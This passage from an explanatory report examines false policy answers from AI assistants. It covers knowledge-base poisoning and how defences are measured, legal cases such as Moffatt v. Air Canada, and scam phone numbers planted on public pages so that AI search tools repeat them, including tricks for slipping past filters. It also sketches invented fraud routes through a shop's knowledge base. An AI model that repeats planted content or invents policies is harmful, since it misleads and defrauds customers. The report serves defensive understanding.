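| Correct | 90 | 30 |
| Refused | 6 | 68 |
| Wrong | 4 | 2 |

Assistants A and B both have an attack success rate of 5%. On an ordinary day with 200 questions and no attack, A sends 12 customers to the staff and B sends 136. During the attack, five of B's 28 answers (18%) are the attacker's, compared with five of A's 90 (6%), so B is also less safe when it does answer. *Socrates-RAG* (2026) therefore argues for measuring reliability together with the share of questions answered.

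In an extreme case reported by Bin Munir and colleagues, attacks on one configuration of RobustRAG succeeded only 1% of the time on HotpotQA, but only 5% of answers were correct. The attack success rate alone would not have revealed the low accuracy. With better settings and fewer questions, attacks succeeded 3.3% of the time and 66.7% of answers were correct. The 5% figure may be unreliable, because a smaller rerun of the first configuration gave 53.3% correct.

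#### Failures that a defence introduces

Dahal and Xiong (2026), in *Prevented is Not Protected*, record four answers to every question: with and without planted text, each with the defence on and off. This lets them count the attacks that a defence prevents and the ones that succeed only when it is on:

net reduction = prevented − introduced

TrustRAG filters suspicious passages and resolves conflicts with the model's own knowledge. In a test on 100 HotpotQA questions with one planted text each, it removed the attacker's answer from 20 responses but introduced it into 20 others, so the number of responses containing that answer stayed at 60. Counting only the prevented attacks would make it appear that TrustRAG had stopped a third of the successful attacks.

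Dahal and Xiong then read all 40 responses that changed with TrustRAG. It had really prevented 16 of the 20 attacks it appeared to prevent, but had introduced only six of the 20 it appeared to introduce. The other 14 responses mentioned the false answer while questioning or rejecting it. An AI judge that looked for endorsement of the false answer found 35 successful attacks without TrustRAG and 11 with it. That made TrustRAG the best defence tested under this scoring rule, although the earlier rule had shown no benefit from it.

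A simpler defence, an instruction to be careful with unreliable evidence, made the model endorse the attacker's answer more often. The share of responses that did so rose from 35% to 61% on HotpotQA and from 42% to 55% on Natural Questions. The test used a small model, Llama-3-8B, and a newer one might respond better. Still, a shop that adds such an instruction to its prompt should test whether it helps.

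A defence's performance can also depend heavily on the strength of the attack, so testing it at only one strength can mislead. On HotpotQA, two detectors that look for unusual retrieval scores stopped 59 of 60 otherwise successful attacks when there was one planted text per question, but none of 96 when there were five.

The effect of TrustRAG on ordinary questions is still unknown. Dahal and Xiong tried to measure it on 200 HotpotQA questions with no poisoned text in the knowledge base, but the AI judge couldn't classify 147 of the answers as correct or incorrect. They also tested adapted versions of the defences, so their figures can't be used to rank the originals.

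Poisoning tests need a control run with no planted passages, even when they don't test a defence. Yigit-Sert first identified the questions that GPT-4o could answer from memory, then supplied passages. GPT-4o got 57% of those questions wrong with three false passages and 38% wrong with three ordinary Wikipedia passages. Much of the apparent damage from poisoning therefore also occurred with ordinary passages.

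### What an operator should report

A shop or public body could use the following measures to judge an assistant before customers use it. They cover accidental errors as well as attacks, and the operator should base each one on its own documents and questions.

| Measure | How to obtain it |
|---|---|
| Attack success rate | Plant false pages and count answers that endorse the false rule, with mentions counted separately |
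| Correct answers under attack | Count them in the same test |
| Clean accuracy | Ask the same questions with nothing planted, with the defence on and off |
| Refusal rate | Report it separately for the clean and poisoned tests |
| Prevented and introduced failures | Compare each answer with the defence on and off |
| Errors from old pages | Add superseded pages and count answers that give the old rule as current |
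| Honest "no policy found" answers | Ask questions that no document answers |
| Handling of real amendments | Count genuine changes that the checks block, and the days until the assistant uses the others |
| Confidence in wrong answers | Report how often the most confident answers are correct, with and without false pages |
| Cost | Report seconds and model calls per question, and the staff time spent on reviews and referrals |

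Every figure should include the number of questions tested. Patil found no successful attacks in 200 questions, but the 95% confidence interval reaches 1.9%. By the same method, a shop that saw no false answers in 30 questions could still have a true rate of about 11%.

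## Reported cases of false policies and who had to answer for them

An operator can use such tests to find false policy statements before the public does. Customers or journalists found the false statements first at Air Canada, at the software company Anysphere and in New York City. Nobody has shown that knowledge poisoning caused any of these cases.

### A refund that Air Canada did not offer

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022. The same day, Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto and asked its chatbot about bereavement fares, the reduced prices for people travelling because of a death in the immediate family. The chatbot answered that customers who had "already travelled" could claim the reduced fare by submitting a refund form within 90 days of the ticket's issue. Air Canada did not in fact allow requests made after the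 trip, and the chatbot's answer linked to the airline's bereavement travel page, which stated this.

Moffatt bought a ticket that day and a return ticket five days later, which together cost 1,640.36 Canadian dollars. An employee on the phone had said the reduced fare would be about $380 each way. Moffatt applied for the refund on 17 November, and months of emails followed. In February 2023, after Moffatt sent a screenshot of the answer, an employee conceded that the chatbot had used "misleading words" and wrote that the airline had noted the problem so it could update the chatbot. The employee also pointed out the link to the correct page, and Air Canada still didn't pay the refund.

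The dispute went to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which decides small claims. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), tribunal member Christopher Rivers treated it as negligent misrepresentation, which covers careless false statements that cause a loss to someone who reasonably relies on them. Moffatt had to prove that each of five elements was more likely than not to be true.

| Element | Basis in the decision |
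|---|---|
| Air Canada owed Moffatt a duty of care | The airline was selling a service to a consumer |
| The statement was untrue, inaccurate or misleading | The airline's own page contradicted it |
| Air Canada made the statement negligently | The airline did not take reasonable care to ensure that its chatbot was accurate |
| Moffatt reasonably relied on it | A customer had no reason to know that one part of the site was accurate and another was not |
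| The reliance caused a loss | Moffatt would not have flown at the last minute for the full fare |

Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot, but did not explain why. Rivers took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". He held the airline responsible for all the information on its website, whether it came from a fixed page or a chatbot. The link to the correct page did not change this, because the airline did not explain why customers should trust that page more than the chatbot, or why they should have to check one part of the site against another.

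Air Canada's third defence relied on its tariff, the document that contains its contract terms. The Civil Resolution Tribunal rejected this defence because the airline described the terms but did not file them as evidence. A company that files its terms could still try the same argument.

Rivers awarded $650.88 in damages, $36.14 in interest and $125 in tribunal fees, for a total of $812.02. Moffatt had claimed $880, but taxes and airport charges would have applied to the reduced fare too. The damages figure contains two small addition errors, and the itemised prices in the decision give $670.88.

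PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026), an article in a payments trade publication, presents the case as a hallucination, but the decision doesn't establish that. Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about what kind of chatbot it used, and the conversation took place before ChatGPT was released at the end of that month. Many customer service chatbots of the time chose from replies that employees had written in advance. If Air Canada's did too, the false refund rule was a document error. Rivers didn't need to know the cause to decide the case, and it remains unknown.

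### A login rule that Cursor did not have

In April 2025, some users of Cursor, Anysphere's AI-powered code editor, found that switching between computers logged them out. One of them wrote to customer support and received an email from "Sam", an AI system. The email, according to eWeek, described a limit of one device per subscription as a "core security feature", but the company had no such rule.

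The story spread on Reddit and Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers, and some users announced that they were cancelling their subscriptions. *A customer support AI went rogue*, a Fortune article (Goldman, 2025), describes a wave of cancellations. *Incident 1039*, in the public AI Incident Database, also mentions cancellations but gives no number, so it is unclear how much revenue Anysphere lost.

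Michael Truell, a co-founder of the company, replied on Reddit that there was no such policy and that customers could use Cursor on several machines. He blamed an incorrect response from a "front-line AI support bot". Slashdot's *Cursor AI's Own Support Bot Hallucinated Its Usage Policy*, which relays a report by The Register, adds that a bug in how login sessions were handled had caused the logouts. Truell apologised, refunded the developer who had complained and said the company now labels AI-written support emails.

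The labels address one of the main complaints. Cassie Kozyrkov, formerly Google's chief decision scientist, had criticised Anysphere for not telling customers that Sam was a bot. A customer who sees a label knows to be more careful, but still can't tell a real login rule from an invented one.

Truell attributed the false rule to hallucination. That is plausible, because if the model had no information about the new bug, any explanation it gave for the customer's repeated logouts would have been a guess. But the press reports don't include the bot's logs, so outsiders can't check whether a misleading document contributed.

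Air Canada's chatbot promised too much, which gave a customer a specific sum to claim. Cursor's bot invented a restriction, and customers left in response. In general, false restrictions are probably harder to notice than false promises. If a shop's AI assistant wrongly told a customer that she had only 14 days to return a jacket, she might keep it, and neither she nor the shop would learn of the mistake. Cursor's users found out because many of them had the same problem and discussed it publicly.

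### New York's chatbot for business owners

New York City launched a chatbot in September 2023 to help business owners with city rules. The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026) recounts tests that the newsroom ran in 2024 with THE CITY, a local outlet. Some of the chatbot's answers would have led employers to illegally take a cut of their workers' tips. Others suggested that landlords could discriminate against tenants with Section 8 vouchers, a federal rent subsidy. The chatbot also told users that businesses could refuse cash, despite a city law enacted in 2020, and failed to give the correct minimum wage.

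Officials already had the Air Canada case in mind at the time. Kevin Kim, the commissioner for small business services, mentioned it during a panel discussion and added, "That can't happen to government" (The Markup, 2024). He worried that the city could not risk losing the public's trust even once.

After the journalists published their findings, the city kept the chatbot online but changed the warnings. The old notice said the bot might occasionally produce "incorrect, harmful or biased content". The new one, according to THE CITY (2024), described the bot as a beta product whose answers might be inaccurate or incomplete. It told users to double-check answers through the links provided and not to treat them as legal or professional advice, even though the service was meant to tell business owners what the rules required of them.

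The city also corrected some answers and seemed to narrow the range of questions the chatbot would take. By 2025, the chatbot was failing to answer questions it should have handled. The New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Office of Technology and Innovation* (2025) describes a test in which auditors asked about trash disposal for businesses. The chatbot first replied that it had no information, then gave a detailed answer when they repeated the question. Typing "nyc" instead of "NYC" could also change the response. The technology office reviewed 48 questions that the chatbot should have handled and listed 23 unanswered ones about government services, including one about who was mayor.

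The auditors and the technology office drew very different conclusions from the same user feedback. People asked more than 2,200 questions in July and August 2025, but they rated only 70 of the answers, 50 of them negatively. The auditors emphasised that 71% of the ratings were negative, while the office preferred a rate close to the share of all questions that drew a negative rating, about 2%. Neither percentage measures satisfaction well, because unhappy users may be more likely to leave a rating, and users who leave none may still have received a wrong answer.

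The office also claimed accuracy above 95%. When the New York City Comptroller's staff recalculated the rate as a share of all questions asked, they got between 84.8% and 92.7% for August 2025. The office's figure also left out answers it had classed as having "room for improvement". An operator that publishes an accuracy rate should therefore state which questions it counted and how it treated partly correct answers.

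In January 2026 the new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, called the chatbot "functionally unusable" and said it cost about half a million dollars. By 4 February the city had taken it down and posted a notice that the beta test had ended. Neither the auditors nor The Markup's 2026 article named a business that had acted on a false answer, so the harm to users is unknown.

The cause is unclear here too. The auditors suggested that updates to the chatbot's underlying data might explain some of the inconsistency. A single planted page could hardly have caused errors about tips, housing and cash payments, and the journalists got the false answers by asking ordinary questions.

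None of these three cases is confirmed to involve someone deliberately poisoning an organisation's own knowledge base. But there are too few cases, and their causes are too poorly documented, to show that such attacks are rare. A company that discovered a planted page might delete it quietly, especially if the page had misled only a few customers.

### Authority and reliance

Air Canada's chatbot had no power to change the airline's fare rules, but the airline still had to pay. An article on the legal website Mondaq, which deals mainly with US law, explains that a chatbot's authority matters for whether the organisation's terms have changed, but doesn't settle whether a customer reasonably relied on an answer that the organisation had made available to her.

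The same answer can therefore fail as a contract and still support another kind of claim. Mondaq lists misrepresentation and unfair or deceptive practices among the possibilities. Another possibility is apparent authority, where an organisation has made it look as though someone could speak for it. A customer might also invoke estoppel, which can stop a party from going back on a statement that someone else has relied on. Some wrong answers create no obligation on any of these grounds.

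At the shop, the customer's claim would depend largely on when she asked. Suppose she bought a jacket, asked about returns on day 10 and was told she had 90 days. If she came back on day 60, she would have lost a refund she could have claimed in time. If she first asked on day 60, the real deadline had already passed, and the false answer did little more than waste a trip. Rivers set damages by asking where Moffatt would have been without the false statement. On that test, the customer who asked on day 10 could claim the price of the jacket, but the one who asked on day 60 probably couldn't.

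Reliance also has to be reasonable, and the organisation's design choices affect whether it is. Mondaq contrasts a chatbot that gives office hours on a public page with one inside a customer's account that addresses her by name and gives her a payment deadline. The customer in the second case has much more reason to think the organisation has looked up her case and answered her question.

#### Disclaimers and correct terms elsewhere

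A company might defend itself by pointing to a notice that its assistant can make mistakes. *Moffatt* did not test this defence, as the decision mentions no such notice on Air Canada's chatbot. Mondaq treats a disclaimer as one fact among several. A general warning may count for little if the company invites important questions, answers them without qualification and makes its staff hard to reach. A specific warning beside the answer, with a link to the rule, should carry more weight. But customers have little reason to ask a shop's assistant about returns if the shop warns them not to rely on any of its answers.

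Publishing the correct policy on another page protects a company less than it might expect. That defence failed in *Moffatt*, even though the page was one click away. But Rivers accepted that Moffatt had relied on the chatbot, and a customer who had read the real policy before buying would have trouble proving reliance.

Companies can also argue that they took reasonable care, because the claim in *Moffatt* required proof of negligence. The case is also a small-claims decision from British Columbia, so it doesn't bind US courts. PYMNTS therefore goes too far in describing *Moffatt* as having established that companies are liable for their AI systems' statements, whether intentional or the result of a model filling a gap. Its headline refers to "Courts", but the article discusses no other ruling. Mondaq finds the case useful because the tribunal needed hardly any new law for AI and applied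 the ordinary rules on careless statements.

The cause of a false answer could matter to this defence. A shop that verified every document, tested its assistant and still fell victim to a skilled insider could credibly argue that it had been careful. That would be harder to argue if a Christmas promotion was still in the index in June. The customer relied on the answer just as reasonably in both cases, so the outcome would depend on the shop's conduct. The admission records and retrieval logs that help engineers find a bad page would then also be evidence of whether the shop had been careful. This is an inference from the elements of the claim, since Rivers had no such argument to weigh.

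#### Statements about what the organisation has done

A chatbot can also mislead a customer about the status of her case. Mondaq gives examples from US banking. Under Regulation E, which covers electronic transfers, a customer can start the bank's error procedure with an oral or written notice that meets the rule's requirements. Under Regulation Z, a formal notice of a credit billing error generally has to be in writing. It must reach the lender's designated address within 60 days after the lender sent the first statement containing the error.

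If a customer types "I dispute this transaction" and the chatbot replies that it has opened a dispute when it has only logged a conversation, she may let the 60-day deadline pass because she believes the bank is already investigating. Cleaning up the knowledge base wouldn't prevent this, since the bank's written rules may be accurate. The bank has to make sure that the message reaches the department that handles disputes and that the chatbot confirms only what has happened.

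Insurers have begun to sell cover for such losses. According to PYMNTS, in May 2025 Lloyd's of London introduced policies, offered through the start-up Armilla, that cover businesses against claims from people harmed by an underperforming AI product. FINRA, which regulates US brokerage firms, listed hallucinations as a compliance concern in its 2026 oversight report.

### The incident record behind OWASP's list

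For its 2026 list, OWASP used a much larger collection of failures. The security company ReversingLabs interviewed Steve Wilson, who founded and co-chairs the project behind the list. His team gathered records of 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases and a database of AI harms, then built classifiers, programs that sort text into categories. Of these records, 6,639, or 86%, had enough detail for the classifiers to sort.

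Earlier editions had relied on practitioners' judgment alone. In 2026 the practitioners' vote counted for 75% of the ranking and the incident record for 25%:

combined score = 0.75 × vote score + 0.25 × incident score

The invented scores below, out of 100, illustrate how this can change a ranking.

| Risk | Vote score | Incident score | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | 95 | 10 | 73.75 |
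| Misinformation | 30 | 90 | 45 |
| Another risk | 40 | 30 | 37.5 |

Misinformation would rank last of the three on the vote alone. Including the incidents moves it to second, well behind prompt injection. With equal weights, Misinformation would score 60 and prompt injection 52.5, so which risk ranks first can depend on the 75/25 weighting.

In the OWASP 2026 LLM Top 10, misinformation rose two places because it ranked near the top in the incident record, although practitioners ranked it near the bottom. Invicti calls this the widest gap on the list. Prompt injection kept first place, but it would have dropped out of the top ten on incidents alone. The project leaders gave incidents only a quarter of the weight because they did not want "one noisy year of data" to overturn practitioners' judgment (Help Net Security, *OWASP 2026 LLM Top 10*, 2026).

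#### Biases in the vote and in the record

Cloud security engineer Advait Patel told ReversingLabs that the vote measures what practitioners worry about. People who defend systems against attackers may pay less attention to a model that invents a login rule without an attacker's help. A complaint about an expired promotion might go to customer service and never reach the security team. Invicti adds that many teams still judge misinformation by how people used language models in the past, when a wrong answer usually stayed in the chat window.

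The incident record has the opposite problem with prompt injection, because it contains few successful attacks. OWASP's leaders attribute this to a "defense effect", meaning that teams work hard to block these attacks, so fewer successful ones reach public databases. That is plausible, but the count could also be low because the threat is rarer than practitioners believe. OWASP would need to know how many attacks the defences had stopped to distinguish between these explanations, and public databases of vulnerabilities and harms are unlikely to include that information.

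Outsiders can see misinformation more easily than attacks that companies keep to themselves. A customer can post a screenshot of a false policy, and a journalist can reproduce the error, as in New York. Misinformation could therefore be overrepresented among recorded cases. But customers who never discover that an answer was false don't report it, so the true number of false answers could be far higher than the number in any database.

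The categories can also hide the cause of an incident. Suppose someone plants the 90-day page in the shop's knowledge base and a customer reports the false answer. Unless the shop checks its logs and publishes what it finds, a person or program sorting the incident would have good reason to file it under Misinformation. Some incidents in that category could therefore be undetected poisoning, though a high count is not evidence of it.

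The category's position also doesn't show how often assistants state false policies, because OWASP's definition covers many kinds of unsupported output. In an example from Invicti, a model reports a software flaw that doesn't exist, and an engineer spends three hours looking for it. Calculating a rate would also require the number of conversations in which assistants gave correct answers, which an incident database doesn't collect.

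OWASP's leaders advise organisations to design the system around a model so that "nothing important breaks" when someone fools it, rather than try to build a model that nobody can fool. For the shop, that could mean refund software that enforces the 30-day limit whatever the assistant says. This would prevent wrong payments, but the customer who waited until day 60 because of the assistant's answer would still lose her refund. Air Canada's staff applied the correct rule when they turned down Moffatt's request, but the airline was liable because its chatbot had already given a different one.

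## Observed fraud through poisoned public sources

Investigators have repeatedly found that criminals plant false customer service numbers on the open web, and that AI search tools then present them as official. These tools include Perplexity, ChatGPT when it searches the web, and AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries above some Google results. The web is their knowledge base, so anyone who can post a review can add to it. Nobody has linked an attacker to the false answers at Air Canada, Anysphere or New York City.

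The planted text usually gives a phone number, not a rule, but otherwise it works like the shop's false 90-day page.

### From a planted page to a payment

The scammers begin by putting a number they control on reputable sites. *SEO Poisoning Is Abusing LLMs* (2025), an alert from the security company ZeroFox, describes dozens of PDFs with false contact details that appeared on a University of Michigan file-sharing site within 24 hours. (SEO, or search engine optimisation, means making pages rank higher in search results.) ZeroFox found similar material on the sites of other universities and Pennsylvania's gambling regulator. The scammers also copied it to the book site Goodreads and posted long lists of links, probably to help search engines find the pages.

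According to the security company Aurascape, they also use a simple question-and-answer format that a model can easily quote. Gizmodo, citing Aurascape's report, adds that the pages match the exact wording of likely questions and repeat the brand name and number several times. These techniques fit the two conditions in PoisonedRAG. Matching the question helps a page get retrieved, and a short, direct answer is easy for the model to adopt.

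A traveller then asks an AI tool how to reach her airline, and it gives her the scammer's number as the official one. She calls, and someone who sounds like an airline employee offers to help and asks for her card details.

Some scammers want more than a card number. Android Central's *Google's AI Overviews led users astray* describes an impostor who asked a customer of Swiggy Instamart, an Indian delivery service with no phone line, to share their screen and accept a request for money. Other impostors persuade callers to install AnyDesk or TeamViewer, programs that let someone else control a device. Dagens PS's *Googles AI-svar serverar bluffnummer* points out that antivirus software doesn't flag these programs because they are genuine. Swedish phone companies have had to block calls from forged numbers since August 2026, but that doesn't protect victims who dial the scammer's number themselves.

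### What a single answer leaves out

The scam is older than AI search. *Don't trust Google for customer service numbers. It might be a scam* (Ovide, 2024) reported apparent impostor numbers for Delta and the cryptocurrency company Coinbase in ordinary Google results. The correct numbers appeared at the very top, while the false ones appeared in odd fonts above the address of an unrelated website, so a careful reader could tell them apart.

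An AI answer can remove all of these cues. The model writes in its own prose, so the odd fonts disappear. It often gives one phone number where a results page lists ten links, which leaves the customer nothing to compare. The answer may also merge several sources, and IlSoftware.it's *Dark Sourcery colpisce 374 aziende manipolando le risposte dei chatbot* observes that readers may take material of very uneven reliability for a single verified fact. Most of these tools still link to their sources, but a customer with a cancelled flight can call the number without opening the link.

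### Scam numbers in 2025

The Washington Post's *Google's AI pointed him to a customer service number* (2025) describes how Alex Rivlin, who needed a shuttle to a cruise ship in Venice, searched Google for Royal Caribbean's customer service number and called the one in the AI Overview. The man who answered knew what the shuttles cost and where they picked up passengers. He explained fees and gratuities persuasively and offered to waive the shuttle fees, and Rivlin agreed to pay $768. The next day Rivlin found two bogus charges on his credit card. He cancelled the card and got the charges reversed.

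The AI answer gave Rivlin only a false phone number. The false policies came from the impostor, who told him which fees applied and which the company would waive.

The newspaper's reporter and Mike Blumenthal, a search analyst, found Google and ChatGPT giving the same number for Disney's and Princess's cruise lines. This is strong evidence that someone planted the number, because a model making up phone numbers would be unlikely to invent the same one for three companies. Google said its results effectively direct people to official contact details for common searches, and that it was working on rarer ones. OpenAI said many of the pages behind ChatGPT's answers seemed to be gone, but that its information could take time to update.

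In December 2025 Aurascape announced what it believed was the first real campaign of this kind. ZeroFox had described the same method more than four months earlier, but Aurascape's examples are more detailed. When its researchers asked an AI assistant for the official Emirates reservations number, it gave them a scam call centre's number. A question about booking a British Airways flight produced the same number. Google's AI Overviews also listed several false Emirates numbers, along with step-by-step booking instructions.

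Aurascape's lead researcher, Qi Deng, said that the model was not hallucinating. The evidence supports this, since the researchers also found scam numbers on the planted pages. His prediction that more false numbers would soon reach users has weaker support. He based it on tests in which the assistant retrieved planted pages containing scam numbers and used other details from them, but still gave the correct number, as it might continue to do.

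Gizmodo could not reproduce the problem. Perplexity declined to give any Emirates number, warned that many of the numbers online belonged to third-party agencies, and sent the reporter to the airline's website. This kind of refusal is only a minor inconvenience to the customer, because the website has the number she needs.

### Dark Sourcery

In September 2026, the company Vigilance Security published research on a campaign called Dark Sourcery. According to Globes' *Israeli experts uncover AI scam as tech giants deny liability* (2026), the researchers detected active attacks on 374 well-known brands, including Delta, Lufthansa, Airbnb and Chase, and found thousands of new posts a day. IlSoftware.it cautions that the 374 figure is the company's own count, not an independent census.

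The scammers put emojis and unusual characters in the phone numbers, which gets them past spam filters but leaves the digits readable to AI tools. They also post each number across university and government sites, forums, social networks and reviews. An airline may have only one official contact page, while the scammers can post thousands of pages with their number. A defence such as RobustRAG, which in effect takes a vote among the retrieved passages, could therefore return the scammers' number. Taking the pages down doesn't always help, because AI answers still draw on copies in web archives.

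The researchers called some of the numbers. According to Kurir's *Pitate ChatGPT za pomoć, a on vas može poslati prevarantima*, the people who answered offered to help with a flight booking or a bank account, and the conversation could then turn to card details. Globes describes call centres that help with legitimate tasks but charge far more than the official price. Customers would have more trouble noticing an inflated price than a theft, because a traveller whose flight is changed as requested may never learn that the airline would have charged less.

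Nobody the researchers contacted took responsibility. Most of the affected companies that replied said the problem wasn't theirs, because nobody had broken into their systems. Google classed misleading AI answers as outside the scope of its Vulnerability Reward Program, which pays people who report security flaws. This exclusion concerns the program's rules, and Google had already acted on several scam numbers that The Washington Post reported.

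OpenAI closed the report because the findings were "not reproducible", arguing that a model's answers vary from one query to the next. They do vary, but a scam can do harm even if it appears in only some answers. Suppose a false number appears in 2% of answers. A reviewer who asks ten times has about an 82% chance of never seeing it (0.98¹⁰ ≈ 0.82), but if 10,000 customers ask once each, about 200 of them get the scammer's number. A saved answer and the planted page it drew on are therefore better evidence than a failed attempt to repeat the result.

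A month later, Couch-Friedman (2026), in *Travel scammers are tricking Google's AI bots with fake search results*, reported that travellers were still losing money this way. One of her cases, summarised in Travel Noire's *Scammers Are Manipulating Google's AI Search Results To Target Travelers*, began when Swiss International Air Lines changed a connection for six passengers in their 70s and 80s. Marcia Hannon tried the number on the tickets, but it no longer worked. After waiting over an hour in the airline's online chat without moving up the queue, she searched Google for a phone number. The man who answered promised to rebook the group and refund their original tickets. He emailed her a card authorisation form with the airline's logo. Soon after she signed it, American Express flagged a $4,500 charge from an unrelated online marketplace before processing it.

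Travel Noire doesn't specify whether Hannon's number came from an AI answer or an ordinary search result, but Couch-Friedman found planted numbers in both. Google's AI Mode, a conversational version of its search, recommended a "Primary US escalation line" for Swiss and cited a fertility clinic's hacked website. Another answer drew on a hacked page at the University of California, Merced. A scam number for Expedia came from spam hosted on Google.com.

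### Fake shops

AI tools can also send customers to false shops. In November 2026, The Verge reported a test by Podqi, a company that protects brands against counterfeits. According to *AI Chatbots Won't Stop Recommending Scam Websites to People Trying to Shop* (Landymore, 2026), Podqi asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity where to buy 151 brands, whether the brands shipped abroad and which regional websites they had. Risky sites appeared in 15% of Perplexity's answers, 8% of ChatGPT's and 4% of Gemini's.

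unwire.hk's *AI 購物搜尋推薦假網店 研究發現有問題網站比例近一成* (2026) reports that 718 of the 4,437 domains in the answers were "risky", a category that included 351 suspected fakes and 367 dead sites. No one can lose money to a dead site, although a criminal could register its address later. The percentages for the three services are therefore not rates of fraud, and headlines about scam sites overstate the result.

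The tools also didn't recommend every risky site they mentioned. Of the answers that showed one, 57% presented it as a place to shop, 34% mentioned it without comment and 9% warned about it. Since risky sites appeared in about 9% of all 6,795 answers, roughly 5% of the total recommended one. ChatGPT gave a warning in 24% of its answers that showed a risky site, while Clubic's *Chatbots IA* reports 2% for Perplexity. About 6% of all ChatGPT answers and almost 15% of all Perplexity answers therefore showed a risky site without a warning.

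Clubic reports risky sites in 6% of answers about where to buy a brand and in 16% of answers about its regional websites. About 40 of the brands had no local shop, so questions about their regional websites had no correct page to retrieve, like the question about gifts at the shop. A site with a name like brand-france.com matched the wording of these questions well. Perplexity named the wrong site as the official one for the clothing brand Stüssy.

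A discontinued website can leave the same gap. The British shoe and bag retailer Russell & Bromley went into administration in January 2026, and the retailer Next absorbed it. In June the scam-checking service Ask Silver found ChatGPT linking to cloned Russell & Bromley shops that took orders and card details but delivered nothing. According to TechSpot's *PSA* (2026), Ask Silver's Anna Jones suggested that someone might have poisoned the model itself. A simpler explanation is that ChatGPT retrieved the sites through search. This fits OpenAI's statement, reported in Infobae's *Los chatbots de IA recomendaron tiendas falsas* (2026), that it had removed the sites from its search index.

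Infobae also describes a larger test by the firm Searchable, which asked the same three services more than 72,000 questions about UK businesses. About one in 15 answers containing web addresses pointed to a broken link, a copy or a different business. Perplexity again did worst, at 10%, compared with 5% for Gemini and 4% for ChatGPT. Perplexity responded to the Podqi test by calling itself "consistently" the most accurate AI in research tests, but didn't explain the Stüssy answer.

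### How common the fraud is

Several of these investigators profit from concern about the problem. Aurascape, ZeroFox and Vigilance Security sell security, and Podqi's clients include Madhappy, one of the brands it tested. Newspaper and travel columnists also found planted numbers, so there is independent evidence that the fraud exists, but the evidence of its scale comes mostly from the companies. ZeroFox, however, rated its own alert as low in criticality.

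Google told WIRED that its anti-spam protections are "highly effective", Moneywise reports. That could be true even though reporters find scam numbers easily. If one answer in a thousand got past the filters, a million searches would produce a thousand false numbers. Judging the claim would require knowing how many searches people make and what share return a false result. In 2024, Ovide noted that Google didn't say how often such listings tricked people.

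Outsiders can't easily measure the rate. Podqi wrote its own questions and included streetwear labels that counterfeiters often target, so its results don't represent ordinary shopping. Answers also vary. ConsumerAffairs (2026) describes an experiment by the marketing agency Fractl in which about half of the recommended brands changed when researchers asked the same question twice.

In April 2026, the phone company Virgin Media O2 announced survey results indicating that a search engine or an AI tool had shown 13% of British people a fake customer service number. The figure doesn't separate search engines from AI tools, and it leaves out people who didn't recognise that a number was fake. ISPreview's *Virgin Media O2 UK Warn AI Tools Directing Customers to Fake Support* (2026) reports that the company gave no details of its sample size or method.

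Total losses are unknown as well. Virgin Media O2 says it has handled cases in which customers called such numbers and were defrauded, but gives no amounts. Rivlin got his charges reversed, and American Express stopped Hannon's. These two best-documented cases may be less costly than most, because people who notice a theft quickly are more likely to recover their money and to tell a reporter about it.

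A wrong phone number in an AI answer does not prove that anyone planted it. For *AI Models Provide Incorrect Phone Numbers 36% of the Time*, the marketing agency Seer Interactive asked seven AI tools 178 questions about brands' phone numbers. Some of the wrong numbers could have been outdated or invented. Android Authority mentions an AI Overview that sent one company's customers to an unrelated business, apparently by mistake. An investigator can look for the number on the cited pages and check whether it also appears under other brands' names. If it appears nowhere, the model probably invented it, although a scammer may have deleted the page.

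Criminals can also exploit a model's hallucinations without poisoning any document. Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes "phantom squatting", in which a model invents a plausible web address and a criminal then registers it. The address leads nowhere at first, but customers who get it from the model after it is registered reach a scam.

### How a planted policy could serve fraud

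None of these investigations found criminals using a company's own knowledge base in this way. The routes below are inferences from the phone scams, the laboratory attacks and who can write to a company's knowledge base. All the examples are invented.

| False text in the shop's knowledge base | How the attacker could profit | What could stop it |
|---|---|---|
| "Returns cost $15, payable in advance to this account" | Customers pay the attacker | The assistant links to the shop's checkout and never gives account details |
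| "Call this number to receive your refund" | An impostor collects card details | The software inserts phone numbers from a locked list |
| "Customers have 90 days to return a purchase" | A reseller returns unsold stock | The refund system enforces 30 days |
| "Refunds under $100 need no receipt" | A thief gets cash for stolen goods | The refund system requires an order number |

The first two frauds target customers. They could be more convincing than a number in a Google answer, because customers are usually told to get contact details from the company's official website, where the shop's assistant is. A small fee would also attract little attention. If the assistant gives 108 false answers a day, as in the earlier example, and one customer in 20 pays the $15 fee, the attacker would collect about $81 a day from people who mostly believe they have paid the shop.

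The other two target the company. A reseller might buy 200 jackets at $80 each, sell 120 in two months and use the 90-day answer to return the other 80 for $6,400. He couldn't honestly claim to have relied on a page he had planted, so a claim like Moffatt's should fail if the shop could prove what he did. But ordinary customers would have received the same answer in good faith, and if the shop honoured it for everyone with a screenshot, the reseller would get his refund too. The fraud would be easier if the assistant could issue refunds itself, unless a separate system checked the purchase date.

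Access is the main obstacle to all four. A scammer can upload a PDF to a neglected university site and reuse the method for hundreds of brands. To poison a private knowledge base, the scammer needs a way into that company's systems, and the attack reaches only its customers. Criminals may therefore prefer the open web as long as it works. Access is easier where an assistant indexes support tickets, supplier files or scraped web pages, and a crawler could copy a planted PDF from the web into the company's knowledge base.

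Blumenthal and the search consultant Lily Ray propose that Google take business phone numbers only from databases of vetted information, a remedy similar to the locked list in the table. Such a list also needs protection against false edits. In 2024 Blumenthal and his collaborators submitted false changes to the phone number of a laptop repair business whose Google listing he controls. On the third try, the false number appeared in Google's results, and Google never notified him.

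## Studies of how people rely on AI answers

A false statement about a return window does harm only when someone acts on it. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) defines overreliance as relying on language models beyond their warranted capabilities. In practice, this means acting on an answer without checking it as much as its reliability warrants. The opposite mistake, underreliance, is also harmful, because a customer who doubts a correct answer about her refund may never claim the money.

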